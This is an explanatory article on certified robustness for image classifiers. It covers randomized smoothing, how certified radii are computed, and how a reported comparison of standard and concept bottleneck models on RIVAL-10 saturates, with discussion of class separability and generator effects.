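# Benchmark saturation in certified robustness: when an easy test set makes different models look equally robust

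## What do smoothed accuracy and the certified radius measure?

An attacker can usually take a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and make the network give a different label by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and a model is robust to the extent that such changes fail. In research on certified robustness, a certification method computes a distance for each input and proves that no change within that distance can alter the model's prediction. Researchers then compare models by these distances over a test set.

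If the classes in a test set are very easy to tell apart, every model may reach the highest score that the procedure can give, so the scores cannot distinguish better models from worse ones. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case on RIVAL-10, a dataset that matches the ten classes of the small-image collection CIFAR-10 to categories from the larger ImageNet collection. The paper compares a standard classifier, which maps an image directly to a label, with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named attributes and then uses them to predict the label. Both scored 100%, and under Gaussian noise their average certified distances differed by at most 0.0001.

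### Attacks and proofs

One way to compare the robustness of two models is to attack both and count the successes. If an attack flips a model's label with a change of size 0.4, the model is not robust at 0.4. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found nothing, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) trace part of that history in *Position*. Training on attacked images stopped single-step attacks, researchers responded with multi-step attacks, a defence known as distillation countered those, and attackers then defeated distillation too.

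A proof covers every attack up to a given size. Ideally, it would give the robust radius, which is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the model's prediction changes, or zero if the model mislabels the input. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) point out in *MACER* that computing this distance for a deep network is very hard and probably intractable. Certification methods therefore compute a lower bound on it, called the certified radius, while successful attacks give an upper bound.

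Certified radii are lower bounds on the robust radius, so when two models are compared, the one with the smaller certified radius may have the larger robust radius. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap between certified and observed robustness as persistent and traces part of it to overly cautious statistics.

A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction stays constant, not that it is correct, so a radius means little without an accuracy figure. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the input. Every input gets a certificate, including all those the classifier mislabels.

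### From noisy copies to a radius

Randomized smoothing, as Cohen and colleagues formulated it, builds a new classifier from any base classifier f. To label an input x, the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel in copies of x and returns the class that f assigns to them most often. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of that noise. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to f, and the proof assumes nothing about how f works inside, so researchers can apply the same procedure to a standard classifier and to a concept bottleneck model.

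Write p_A for the probability that f gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed prediction stays the same under every perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. If only p_A is known, the worst case is that a single other class has all the remaining probability. Then p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to its one-sided form, R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

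The one-sided form comes from a worst-case argument. Perturbing x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Only f's share of votes for class A on the original cloud is known, so the proof uses whichever base classifier with that share loses the most votes when the cloud moves. That classifier divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. If the perturbation has length d, the share of class A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which is above one half exactly when d is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Nobody can prove a larger radius from the class probabilities alone, since the worst-case classifier fits them too. A real network may be nothing like that worst case, which is another reason why certified radii tend to underestimate the true robustness.

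For a neural network p_A has no exact formula, so the procedure estimates it by sampling:

1. It runs f on a small batch of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues use 100) and takes the most frequent class as its candidate.
2. It draws a fresh and much larger batch, 100,000 copies in their experiments, and counts the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first batch would bias the count upwards, because the candidate won that batch.
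3. It computes a lower confidence bound on p_A from the count.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, it returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from an exact confidence interval for a proportion. For k votes out of n, the bound is the value of p at which k or more votes would occur with probability α. Smaller values of p are rejected because they would make a count that high even less likely. The true p_A is at or above the bound with probability at least 1 − α, so with the usual α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius for a given input.

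### One input worked through

If σ = 0.25 and f labels 900 of 1,000 noisy copies "truck", the raw share of 0.900 would give a radius of 0.25 × 1.282 = 0.320. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.867, and Φ⁻¹(0.867) is about 1.114, so the certified radius is 0.279. The radius is 0.041 smaller because only 1,000 samples were used. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound rises to 0.897 and the radius to 0.316 for the same model.

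For the same input, the worst-case argument guarantees "truck" at least 76% of the votes after a perturbation of length 0.1 and at least 62% after one of length 0.2. The guarantee falls to 50% at 0.279, which is the certified radius. This radius covers a change of about 71 out of 255 levels in one colour value, or about 7 levels in each of a hundred values. Had "truck" received fewer than 550 of the 1,000 votes, the bound would have fallen below one half and the procedure would have abstained, even though "truck" might still have been well ahead of every other class.

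The radius grows faster as p_A approaches 1. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ, the same gain as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. Differences in radius between robust models therefore come mainly from small differences in p_A near 1, and a finite number of samples limits how close to 1 the lower bound on p_A can get.

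Zhang and colleagues use the two-sided formula, which needs a lower bound for the winner and upper bounds for the rivals that all hold simultaneously. They therefore divide the permitted error among the bounds. With C classes and an overall confidence of 95%, each bound gets an error probability of 0.05/(2C). Whether the two-sided radius is larger than the one-sided radius depends on how the losing votes are distributed. In a ten-class problem where the winner gets 900 of 1,000 votes and the runner-up gets 60, the two-sided radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.313, against 0.298 for the one-sided form at the same 95% confidence. If all 100 losing votes go to a single rival, the two-sided radius drops to 0.282. Delattre and colleagues note that the one-sided radius is never larger when the probabilities are known exactly, but dividing the permitted error can make it larger. The two-sided form can also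 certify a winner with less than half of the votes. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, it gives a radius of 0.089, while the one-sided form abstains. Radii from different procedures are therefore not interchangeable, even at the same σ.

Radii from different kinds of noise also can't be compared directly. In latent-space smoothing, Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the numerical code that an image generator turns into a picture, rather than to the pixels. The formula is the same, but the radius is a distance between codes and has no fixed equivalent in pixels.

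Concept-space smoothing randomly flips each of the generator's attributes with probability ρ, and the certified radius is a whole number of flips. Suppose ρ = 0.05 and an adversary flips one attribute. Before the adversary's flip, 95% of the noisy copies have that attribute in its original state, and afterwards only 5% do. In the worst case, the winning class includes all the copies with the attribute in its original state, whose share falls from 95% to 5%, plus some copies with it flipped, whose share grows nineteenfold. For the total to stay above one half, the flipped copies' initial share must exceed about 2.4%, so certifying a single flip takes a p_A of about 0.974. An input that just misses this threshold gets a radius of zero.

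### From radii to scores

Each input now has either an abstention or a label with a radius. Researchers summarize these results in a few scores.

Smoothed accuracy is the share of inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, with abstentions counted as errors. Which labels count as correct depends on the reference used. Zhang and colleagues keep only inputs on which both models agree before noise is added, and treat the shared prediction as correct. Their smoothed accuracy therefore measures whether the prediction stays the same under noise, so an image to which both models give the same wrong label can still count as a success.

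Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly with a certified radius larger than r. Plotted against r it gives a falling curve. The average certified radius is the mean radius over the test set with errors counted as zero, and it equals the area under that curve. Some studies, that of Zhang and colleagues among them, average over the correctly labelled inputs only. This can reverse a ranking, as an invented test set of five inputs shows:

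| | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Radius on input 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Radius on input 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Radius on input 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Radius on input 4 | 0.20 | abstains |
| Radius on input 5 | 0.10 | wrong label |
| Smoothed accuracy | 100% | 60% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.15 | 80% | 60% |
| Average radius, errors as zero | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Average radius, correct inputs only | 0.36 | 0.45 |

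Model W is worse than Model V on every input but has the higher average in the last row. Its average excludes the two hard inputs because it fails on them. Model V labels them correctly, but with small radii that lower its average.

Something similar happens in real results. On a harder variant of RIVAL-10 with fifteen classes and ρ = 0.05, Zhang and colleagues report a smoothed accuracy of 94.4% and an average radius of 0.862 flips for the standard classifier, against 97.8% and 0.859 for the concept bottleneck model. The standard classifier is slightly ahead on radius alone. The procedure can certify at most one flip at these settings, so a radius of 0.862 means that about 86% of the correctly labelled inputs withstand one flip. The shares of all inputs, including mislabelled ones, are about 81% for the standard classifier and 84% for the concept bottleneck model, which puts the concept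 bottleneck model ahead. The difference between 0.862 and 0.859 was also too small to count as a lead, since the averages varied by 0.016 and 0.006 across the five random subsets of the test. The accuracy gap of 3.4 points is about five times the corresponding variation.

The prediction flip rate, a score that involves no proof, is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes under a sampled perturbation, so lower is better. Like a failed attack, a rate of zero shows only that the perturbations tried did not change a label.

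### Saturation and separability

A measure is saturated when models score at or so near its limit that it cannot rank them. Equal scores alone don't show saturation, because two models that both reach a smoothed accuracy of 70% had room to score differently and may well be about equally robust. At 100%, models could differ a good deal in robustness and still get the same score.

A measure can also saturate at the bottom of its scale. CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of 200 bird species, and its classes are much harder to tell apart. On this dataset, at ρ = 0.05, both of Zhang and colleagues' models had a smoothed accuracy of 100%, the maximum, and their average radii were 0.002 and 0.001 flips, close to the minimum of zero. Neither measure gives a reason to prefer one model. The flip rates on the same dataset saturate gradually as the perturbation grows. Under the smallest perturbation of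 the generator's code, the standard classifier changed 27.1% of its labels and the concept bottleneck model changed 31.4%. Under the largest, they changed 92.6% and 93.2%. The gap shrank from about four points to less than one, as it must when both rates approach 100%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the tie on RIVAL-10 to "strong class separability". The phrase can refer to distances between images, distances between features, or accuracy under noise, and a dataset can be strongly separable in one of these senses but not in another.

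The distance between two images depends only on the data. If two images with different labels are a distance D apart, measured in the same space as the perturbation, then no model that labels both correctly can have robust radii around them that add up to more than D. This is because regions with different predictions cannot overlap.

The distance between features, the internal numbers a network computes from an image before assigning a label, depends on the network as well as the data. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of distance to estimate how similar the classes in their harder variants are, after a large language model has picked the similar and dissimilar classes to add. They compute a central feature vector for each class with a ResNet-50, a common image network, and measure how far apart the centres are. These distances don't account for how widely each class spreads around its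 centre, so classes with distant centres may still overlap.

Accuracy under noise is the share of noisy copies of an input that the base classifier labels correctly. For an input it gets right, this share is p_A, the number used in the radius formula, so explaining large radii by separability measured this way is nearly circular. Distances between images or between features avoid this circularity, but the two can give opposite results. For example, photographs of two similar bird species against different backgrounds may be far apart in pixels but close together in features.

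## What happened when two models were compared on RIVAL-10?

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a concept bottleneck makes an image classifier more robust, because earlier studies had given opposite answers. They did not set out to study saturation. Working through a short list of attributes could make the model more robust, because it loses fine detail that an attacker might exploit, or less robust, because the attacker can also target the attributes.

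In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) found concept bottleneck models more robust to attacks than standard convolutional networks, particularly the models that learn attributes first and labels afterwards. But in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) found such models vulnerable to attacks that erase attributes from a model's description of an image or introduce false ones. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), these attacks do not change the predicted label. A model could therefore keep every label under attack and still get the attributes wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from differences like this in what researchers measure and how they perturb the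 image, so they designed an experiment that varies both.

### The dataset

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) originally made RIVAL-10 for *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, to find out how far classifiers rely on the object in a picture and how far on its background. They sorted about 26,000 ImageNet images into ten classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Paid annotators then recorded which of 18 attributes each image shows and outlined where each one appears. Eleven attributes are parts or details: wheels, wings, tail, beak, horns, mane, ears, floppy ears, a long snout, coloured eyes and text. The other seven describe the whole object as tall, long, rectangular, metallic, patterned, hairy or wet.

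Each class combines two ImageNet categories. The dogs are Labrador and golden retrievers, the birds are goldfinches and house finches, and the "deer" are gazelles and impalas. This removes many of the hard distinctions in ImageNet, such as the one between a Labrador and a golden retriever.

The attributes alone almost determine the class. A linear classifier given only the 18 attribute labels reaches 93.3% accuracy. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) treats an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. By that rule, trucks have six relevant attributes: wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text. Few other things in the dataset have this combination, so a model that has to classify images by these attributes loses little accuracy.

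Ordinary accuracy on RIVAL-10 was close to its limit from the beginning. Moayeri and colleagues took 21 pretrained networks, froze them and trained only a new final layer for each. Every network exceeded 90%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 99.10%. They acknowledge that some of this accuracy may come from overlap between the test images and the ImageNet data on which most of the networks had trained. The high scores suited their purpose because no model started with a serious disadvantage. When they added pixel noise with standard deviations from about 0.12 to 0.82, for pixel values between 0 and 1, the models' accuracies diverged widely. The ten-class test can therefore show differences between models under some kinds of noise.

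### Two models with one backbone

Both of Zhang and colleagues' models use the same pretrained ResNet-50 to turn an image into a vector of features. The standard classifier computes its label directly from these features. The other model is a post-hoc concept bottleneck, a design that *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduced to convert an existing network without retraining it.

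The conversion starts with a set of images that have a given attribute and a set that lack it. A linear classifier finds the direction in feature space that separates the two sets. For a new image x with features f(x), the score for attribute i is

sᵢ = ⟨f(x), cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖²,

where cᵢ is the direction for that attribute. The score measures how far the features extend along cᵢ. A second linear model, trained to use few attributes, then computes the label from the scores.

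The two models on RIVAL-10 are therefore identical up to the feature vector, which one of them then reduces to 18 numbers. Noise that barely changes the features will rarely change either model's label.

The bottleneck can still reduce accuracy. With 170 attributes borrowed from another dataset, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' converted model scored 77.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.8% for the original. On the bird dataset CUB-200-2011, it scored 58.8%, compared with 61.2%. Zhang and colleagues' comparison excludes such differences because they test only inputs on which their two models agree.

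### Perturbing the generator

It is difficult to remove the wheels from a photograph of a truck without changing anything else, so Zhang and colleagues work with image generators, BigGAN for RIVAL-10 and StyleGAN for the birds. They place a concept autoencoder inside each generator, a method Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*. The first half of the generator turns a random code into an intermediate representation. The autoencoder translates this into attribute values and back, and the second half of the generator draws the picture. The generator stays frozen, so only the autoencoder needs training.

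This arrangement allows two kinds of perturbation. Geometric perturbations add noise of length up to ε to the random code, with ε between 0.05 and 0.8. Semantic perturbations change τ randomly chosen attributes, with τ between 1 and 10. The autoencoder stores two numbers for each attribute, one for its presence and one for its absence. Swapping them turns "wheels" into "no wheels" and keeps the values in their usual range. Zhang and colleagues use all 18 attributes on RIVAL-10 and 15 of the 112 for the birds, chosen by frequency.

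A swap doesn't always change the picture as intended. Kulkarni and colleagues report that their autoencoder's interventions succeeded about 47% of the time on face images. If the rate on RIVAL-10 is similar, some labels may have stayed the same after a swap only because the picture still showed the original attribute. Such failed swaps would make both classifiers look more stable than they are, but wouldn't favour either, since both receive the same pictures.

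Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers on 21,098 RIVAL-10 photographs, but the certificates and flip rates apply to images generated by BigGAN. The researchers warn that results could differ for photographs outside the generator's range.

Each test uses five random subsets of 200 inputs, which may overlap, and both models run on the same inputs. Each input is certified using 1,000 noisy copies, at an overall confidence of 95%. The noise level σ in latent space is 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.30, and the flip probability ρ in concept space is 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. The reference label is the models' shared prediction, so both start at 100% accuracy. This means dropping the inputs on which they disagree, which removes the images where their differences are easiest to see.

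### Opposite limits

The table gives the prediction flip rates in per cent.

| Perturbation | Birds, standard | Birds, bottleneck | RIVAL-10, standard | RIVAL-10, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ε = 0.1 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ε = 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ε = 0.5 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ε = 0.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 attribute | 42.7 | 45.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
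| 2 attributes | 58.4 | 60.9 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 5 attributes | 77.7 | 80.1 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 10 attributes | 90.0 | 90.4 | 6.22 | 6.13 |

On RIVAL-10, even the largest geometric perturbation changed about one label in 5,000. Swapping ten of the 18 attributes changed about 6% of the labels, and the 0.09-point gap between the models was far smaller than the 0.6 to 0.7-point variation across subsets.

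The geometric perturbations were large enough to change several of the generator's attributes. Zhang and colleagues trained separate classifiers to detect these changes. At ε = 0.8, an average of 8.4 of the 18 attributes changed on RIVAL-10, compared with 4.1 of 15 on the birds. On the birds, the smallest perturbation moved the bottleneck model's attribute scores by an average distance of 1.28 and changed 31.4% of the labels, while a perturbation of ε = 0.3 on RIVAL-10 moved the scores by the same distance and changed no labels. The difference in changed labels is large, although the distances are only roughly comparable because the two models use different attributes.

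Latent-space smoothing gave the same picture. Each cell shows smoothed accuracy followed by the average certified radius.

| σ | Birds, standard | Birds, bottleneck | RIVAL-10, standard | RIVAL-10, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2%, 0.0228 | 97.4%, 0.0215 | 100%, 0.0246 | 100%, 0.0246 |
| 0.05 | 88.4%, 0.0747 | 84.9%, 0.0672 | 100%, 0.1232 | 100%, 0.1232 |
| 0.10 | 81.7%, 0.1034 | 77.2%, 0.0918 | 100%, 0.2463 | 100%, 0.2463 |
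| 0.30 | 62.4%, 0.1263 | 57.1%, 0.1183 | 100%, 0.7376 | 100%, 0.7375 |

At the three lower noise levels, the average radii on RIVAL-10 were identical to four decimal places across the five subsets. Pictures of frogs, ships and trucks would normally differ in how much noise they tolerate. The constant averages suggest that almost every picture received the same radius, as happens when the model assigns all the noisy copies of a picture to one class.

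Zhang and colleagues describe the concept-space certificates on RIVAL-10 as saturated too. This is right at ρ = 0.05, where both models averaged exactly one flip, the most the procedure can certify at that setting. At ρ = 0.10, the standard classifier averaged 1.834 flips and the bottleneck model 1.822, out of a possible two. At ρ = 0.20, they averaged 3.000 and 3.084 out of a possible four, which left room for a difference. The bottleneck model's lead of 0.084 is small and occurs at a single setting, but it is about three times the variation across subsets, which doesn't fit the description of the test as saturated.

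### What the birds showed

The bird results slightly favour the standard classifier, which had the lower flip rate at all nine settings. Tested separately, each of the nine differences is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With nine tests, some differences could reach that level by chance, and after a correction for this, only the difference at five swapped attributes remains significant. The test may overstate even that result's significance, because it treats the five subsets as independent although they can share images.

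Under latent-space smoothing, the standard classifier was more accurate and had a larger radius at every noise level from σ = 0.05 upwards. At σ = 0.01 the bottleneck model was slightly more accurate but had the smaller radius. Zhang and colleagues also tested PixPNet, a classifier that compares parts of an image with learned example parts. At σ = 0.05 its accuracy was 88.9%, close to the standard classifier's 88.4%, but its average radius was only 0.0553, against 0.0747. So on the birds, certified radii could differ between models even when their accuracies were nearly equal.

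The near-zero concept-space certificates on the birds are consistent with the flip rates, since changing a single attribute altered more than 40% of the labels. The smoothed accuracy was still 100% at ρ = 0.05, mostly because the noise often changes no attributes. With 15 attributes that each flip with probability 0.05, about 46% of the noisy copies are unaltered (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). These copies all vote for the original label, so another class is unlikely to win. At ρ = 0.10 the share of unaltered copies drops to 21%, and accuracy falls to 95.1% for the standard classifier and 95.8% for the bottleneck model.

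Deliberate attacks on the bird images gave a different ranking. Zhang and colleagues used APGD-CE, an attack that follows the model's gradients to find a change that causes errors, and ran it through the generator and classifier together. The table shows the share of labels that stayed the same under attack.

| Attack | Standard | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Latent code, size 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
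| Latent code, size 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Attributes, size 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Attributes, size 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The bottleneck model withstood attacks on the code better than the standard classifier did, but it withstood attacks on the attributes worse. The standard classifier had done slightly better under random noise in the code, so the ranking depends on whether the perturbation is random or chosen to do harm, as well as on where it enters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck changes where a model is vulnerable without making it more robust overall. The bird results support this, but the original RIVAL-10 results provide almost no evidence for it because neither model had visible weak points on most measures.

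### More attributes and another backbone

Zhang and colleagues next kept the ten classes but added more attributes. They asked a large language model for 18 more that were relevant to the classes, then repeated the tests with 27 and 36 attributes. A longer list might have revealed a difference between the models that didn't show up with the original one.

Under latent-space smoothing, the two models still looked almost equally robust after attributes were added. With 27 attributes, both had 100% smoothed accuracy, and their average radii at σ = 0.10 were 0.2513 and 0.2511. With 36 attributes, their curves again largely overlapped. The radii with 27 attributes are about 2% larger than the original 0.2463, but this isn't evidence that extra attributes help, because models built on DenseNet-161 reached similarly high values with only 18 attributes, and a slightly different confidence setting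 would raise the highest reportable radius by the same amount.

Changing the attributes directly produced larger effects. In the table below, the standard classifier comes first in each pair.

| Number of attributes | Flip rate, 10 swapped | Certified flips, ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79%, 5.74% | 3.000, 3.084 |
| 27 | 9.42%, 9.29% | 2.002, 2.011 |
| 36 | 2.65%, 3.11% | 2.152, 2.200 |

The length of the list mattered far more than the choice of model. Going from 18 to 27 attributes reduced the certified radius by about one flip for both models, while the models never differed by more than a tenth of a flip. The flip rates rose at 27 attributes and then fell. Ten swaps affect more than half of an 18-item list but little more than a quarter of a 36-item one, which partly explains the fall but not the rise.

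Zhang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck model did slightly better with 27 attributes because some of the swapped ones were redundant, and worse with 36 because the additions were correlated or unevenly useful. But the lead at 27 is only 0.13 points, and the rates there varied by 0.9 to 1.0 points across subsets, so it may be due to chance. The gap at 36 is 0.46 points, more than twice the variation at that size. The paper reports flip rates for 18 attributes twice, as 6.22% and 6.13% in the main comparison and as 5.79% and 5.74% in this one. Each model's rate changed by about 0.4 points between the two measurements, while the models differed by less than 0.1 points in each.

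The DenseNet-161 models tied almost as closely on the ten classes, except at the highest noise level, σ = 0.30. There, the bottleneck version had an average radius of 0.7523 and the standard version 0.7420, a gap about five times the larger of the two models' variations across subsets. With ResNet-50 and 27 attributes, the standard classifier was ahead at the same noise level, by 0.7511 to 0.7498. More noise evidently begins to separate the models, but which version is ahead changes with the network and the attributes, so the results provide little evidence about bottlenecks in general.

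Zhang and colleagues attribute the tie to class separability, arguing that the generated images lie so far from any decision boundary in latent space that ordinary noise never reaches one. The near-zero flip rates are consistent with this explanation, but they could also occur if the shared backbone, the agreement filter or the generator kept both models stable. The tests on the original ten classes can't distinguish between these possibilities. To make the task harder, Zhang and colleagues went back to the 18 original attributes and added classes.

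## Is class separability the cause?

According to the separability explanation, well-separated classes leave the images far from any decision boundary, so noise rarely changes a vote and most images get the radius of a unanimous vote, which is the largest that the procedure can report. Large radii follow arithmetically from distant boundaries, but Zhang and colleagues do not test separately whether the classes are far apart or whether the images lie far from a boundary.

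### From distance to votes

Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance d from an input. The share of noisy copies that stay on the input's side is p_A = Φ(d/σ), so the chance that all 1,000 copies get the same label as the input is (p_A)^1000.

| Distance to boundary | p_A | Chance of a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 0.977 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 3σ | 0.9987 | 26% |
| 3.2σ | 0.9993 | 50% |
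| 4σ | 0.99997 | 97% |
| 5σ | 0.9999997 | 99.97% |

Beyond about 4σ, extra distance to the boundary barely affects the score, so models with boundaries 4σ and 40σ away will nearly always get the same radius. Large distances would therefore produce the tie on RIVAL-10.

The reverse doesn't follow, because p_A can be near 1 even when a boundary is close. Random noise is spread across all dimensions, so in a code of 128 numbers, a random change of length 0.8 typically moves only about 0.07 along any given direction. If a flat boundary lay 0.3 away in one direction, fewer than one such change in 50,000 would cross it, but an attacker who knew the direction could cross it easily.

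On the birds, most of the standard classifier's labels stayed the same under weak random noise in the code, but a weak attack changed most of them. Zhang and colleagues report no such attack on RIVAL-10. The certificates can't substitute for an attack because they apply only to the smoothed classifier. Running the same attack on the RIVAL-10 images would be the most direct test of whether those images lie far from a boundary.

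### How far apart are differently labelled images?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. They wanted to know whether robust models lose accuracy because some images of different classes are nearly identical. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every training and test image, they searched the training set for the closest image with a different label.

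The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, next to the perturbation size that researchers usually allow an attacker. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a selection of ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance ÷ attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
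| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

Yang and colleagues summarize the separation as three to seven times the usual attack size. This fits the first three datasets, but by their own figures it is 36 times for Restricted ImageNet. They left out a few faulty images. In SVHN, for example, they removed three of 73,257 because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy picture.

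An attacker can move either of two images towards the other, so the distance between them has to exceed twice the attack size. All four datasets meet this condition, although SVHN does so only narrowly (a distance of 0.094 against a threshold of 0.062).

Yang and colleagues then prove that this much separation makes a perfectly accurate and robust classifier possible. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest unperturbed image. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from its original and more than r from every image in another class, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

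The proof requires every possible member of each class, which no training set contains. It shows that a robust classifier exists, but not that training will find one. When the researchers tested existing methods, the ones that produced the most robust networks also left large gaps between accuracy on training and test images.

The distance between images therefore limits how robust a model can be, but models can fall short of that limit by very different amounts. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared two ways of training robust networks on CIFAR-10. The two methods differed by up to 25 percentage points in error on unperturbed images and by up to 15 in error under attack. Certified scores on CIFAR-10 also vary widely between models. Since the images are equally far apart for every model, their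 separation alone can't produce a tie.

Pixel distances also have little bearing on the RIVAL-10 certificates, because the noise there acts on the generator's code. The relevant distance would be between codes.

### An experiment that varied the margin

De Bartolomeis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled the class separation. They placed one class on each of two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, so the margin, which is the smallest distance between the classes, is the difference between the two radii. They drew 500 points, allowed perturbations of length 4 and trained networks with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons.

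They compared two training methods. Adversarial training attacks each training example and teaches the network to classify the result correctly. Certified training, in the version they used, calculates a region that contains every output the network could give under the allowed perturbations and teaches the network to be correct throughout that region. The region is larger than it needs to be because an exact calculation would take too long.

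As the margin shrank, certified training fell further behind adversarial training. The gap in error reached about 30 percentage points on unperturbed data and 35 under attack. The two methods performed much more similarly when the margin was wide. Since the margin was the only feature of the data that changed, this is the effect we would expect if class separability were the cause.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that a narrow margin does more harm to certified training because the oversized region then extends across the true boundary, so the network is trained to meet requirements it cannot satisfy. To measure how oversized the region was, they counted the neurons that the allowed perturbations could switch on or off, and this count rose as the margin shrank. They acknowledge that they could not vary the count alone, so the evidence for the mechanism is correlational.

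Randomized smoothing never calculates such a region, so it has no equivalent mechanism. The experiment therefore supports the idea that widely separated classes can hide differences between models, but it can't show that they did so on RIVAL-10.

The researchers did not repeat the experiment on CIFAR-10 because, they write, changing the margin of an image dataset is "not feasible". On the spheres, the experimenter chooses the margin. In CIFAR-10, it is the distance between the two closest photographs with different labels. Deleting one of them would raise the margin and leave the task almost unchanged. Moving whole classes apart would mean altering many photographs, which would change what they show, or removing many, which would leave fewer for training.

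A practical substitute for changing the margin is to enlarge the perturbation. On both the spheres and CIFAR-10, the gap between the two training methods widened steadily as the allowed perturbation grew.

Real datasets show a similar pattern. The gap in error on unperturbed images was at most 2 points on MNIST and reached 25 points on CIFAR-10, whose classes are much closer together in Yang and colleagues' measurements. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, and the allowed perturbations weren't the same. On MNIST, certified training even did better under one type of attack.

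### Did the generator hold the class fixed?

The most serious alternative explanation concerns BigGAN, the generator behind the RIVAL-10 images. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) describes its two separate inputs, a code z of random numbers and a class label, which the network converts into a separate vector. To draw a golden retriever, a user supplies the label for golden retrievers and any random code. The code determines details such as the pose.

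In this design, adding noise to z changes which golden retriever appears, but the label stays the same, so the generator still produces a golden retriever. The classifier then has to recognize different golden retrievers, which is much easier than resisting a change that could turn the dog into a cat.

The same code can also produce a dog or a truck, depending on the label. Brock and colleagues show this by keeping z constant while moving gradually from one class to another, and the pose often stays the same. The classes in such a generator share the same codes, so the code does not separate them. An image could be far from every boundary in the code because, with the label fixed, no change to the code produces another class.

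Zhang and colleagues describe their generator as a function of the code alone and do not say what happens to the class label. Kulkarni and colleagues tested their concept autoencoder on four other kinds of generator but not on BigGAN, so their method doesn't settle this either.

Some of the results are consistent with BigGAN being given a fixed class label. Swapping ten of the 18 attributes changed only about 6% of the labels on RIVAL-10, even though a photograph's attributes nearly determine its class. BigGAN feeds the class vector into every block of the network, including those after the autoencoder, so a fixed label would keep pushing the image towards the original class after the attributes had changed.

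Class information might also survive a swap through a part of Kulkarni and colleagues' autoencoder that uses 40 numbers to represent whatever the named attributes miss. Swaps don't change these numbers. The formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper includes only the attributes, so it is unclear whether they kept the 40 numbers.

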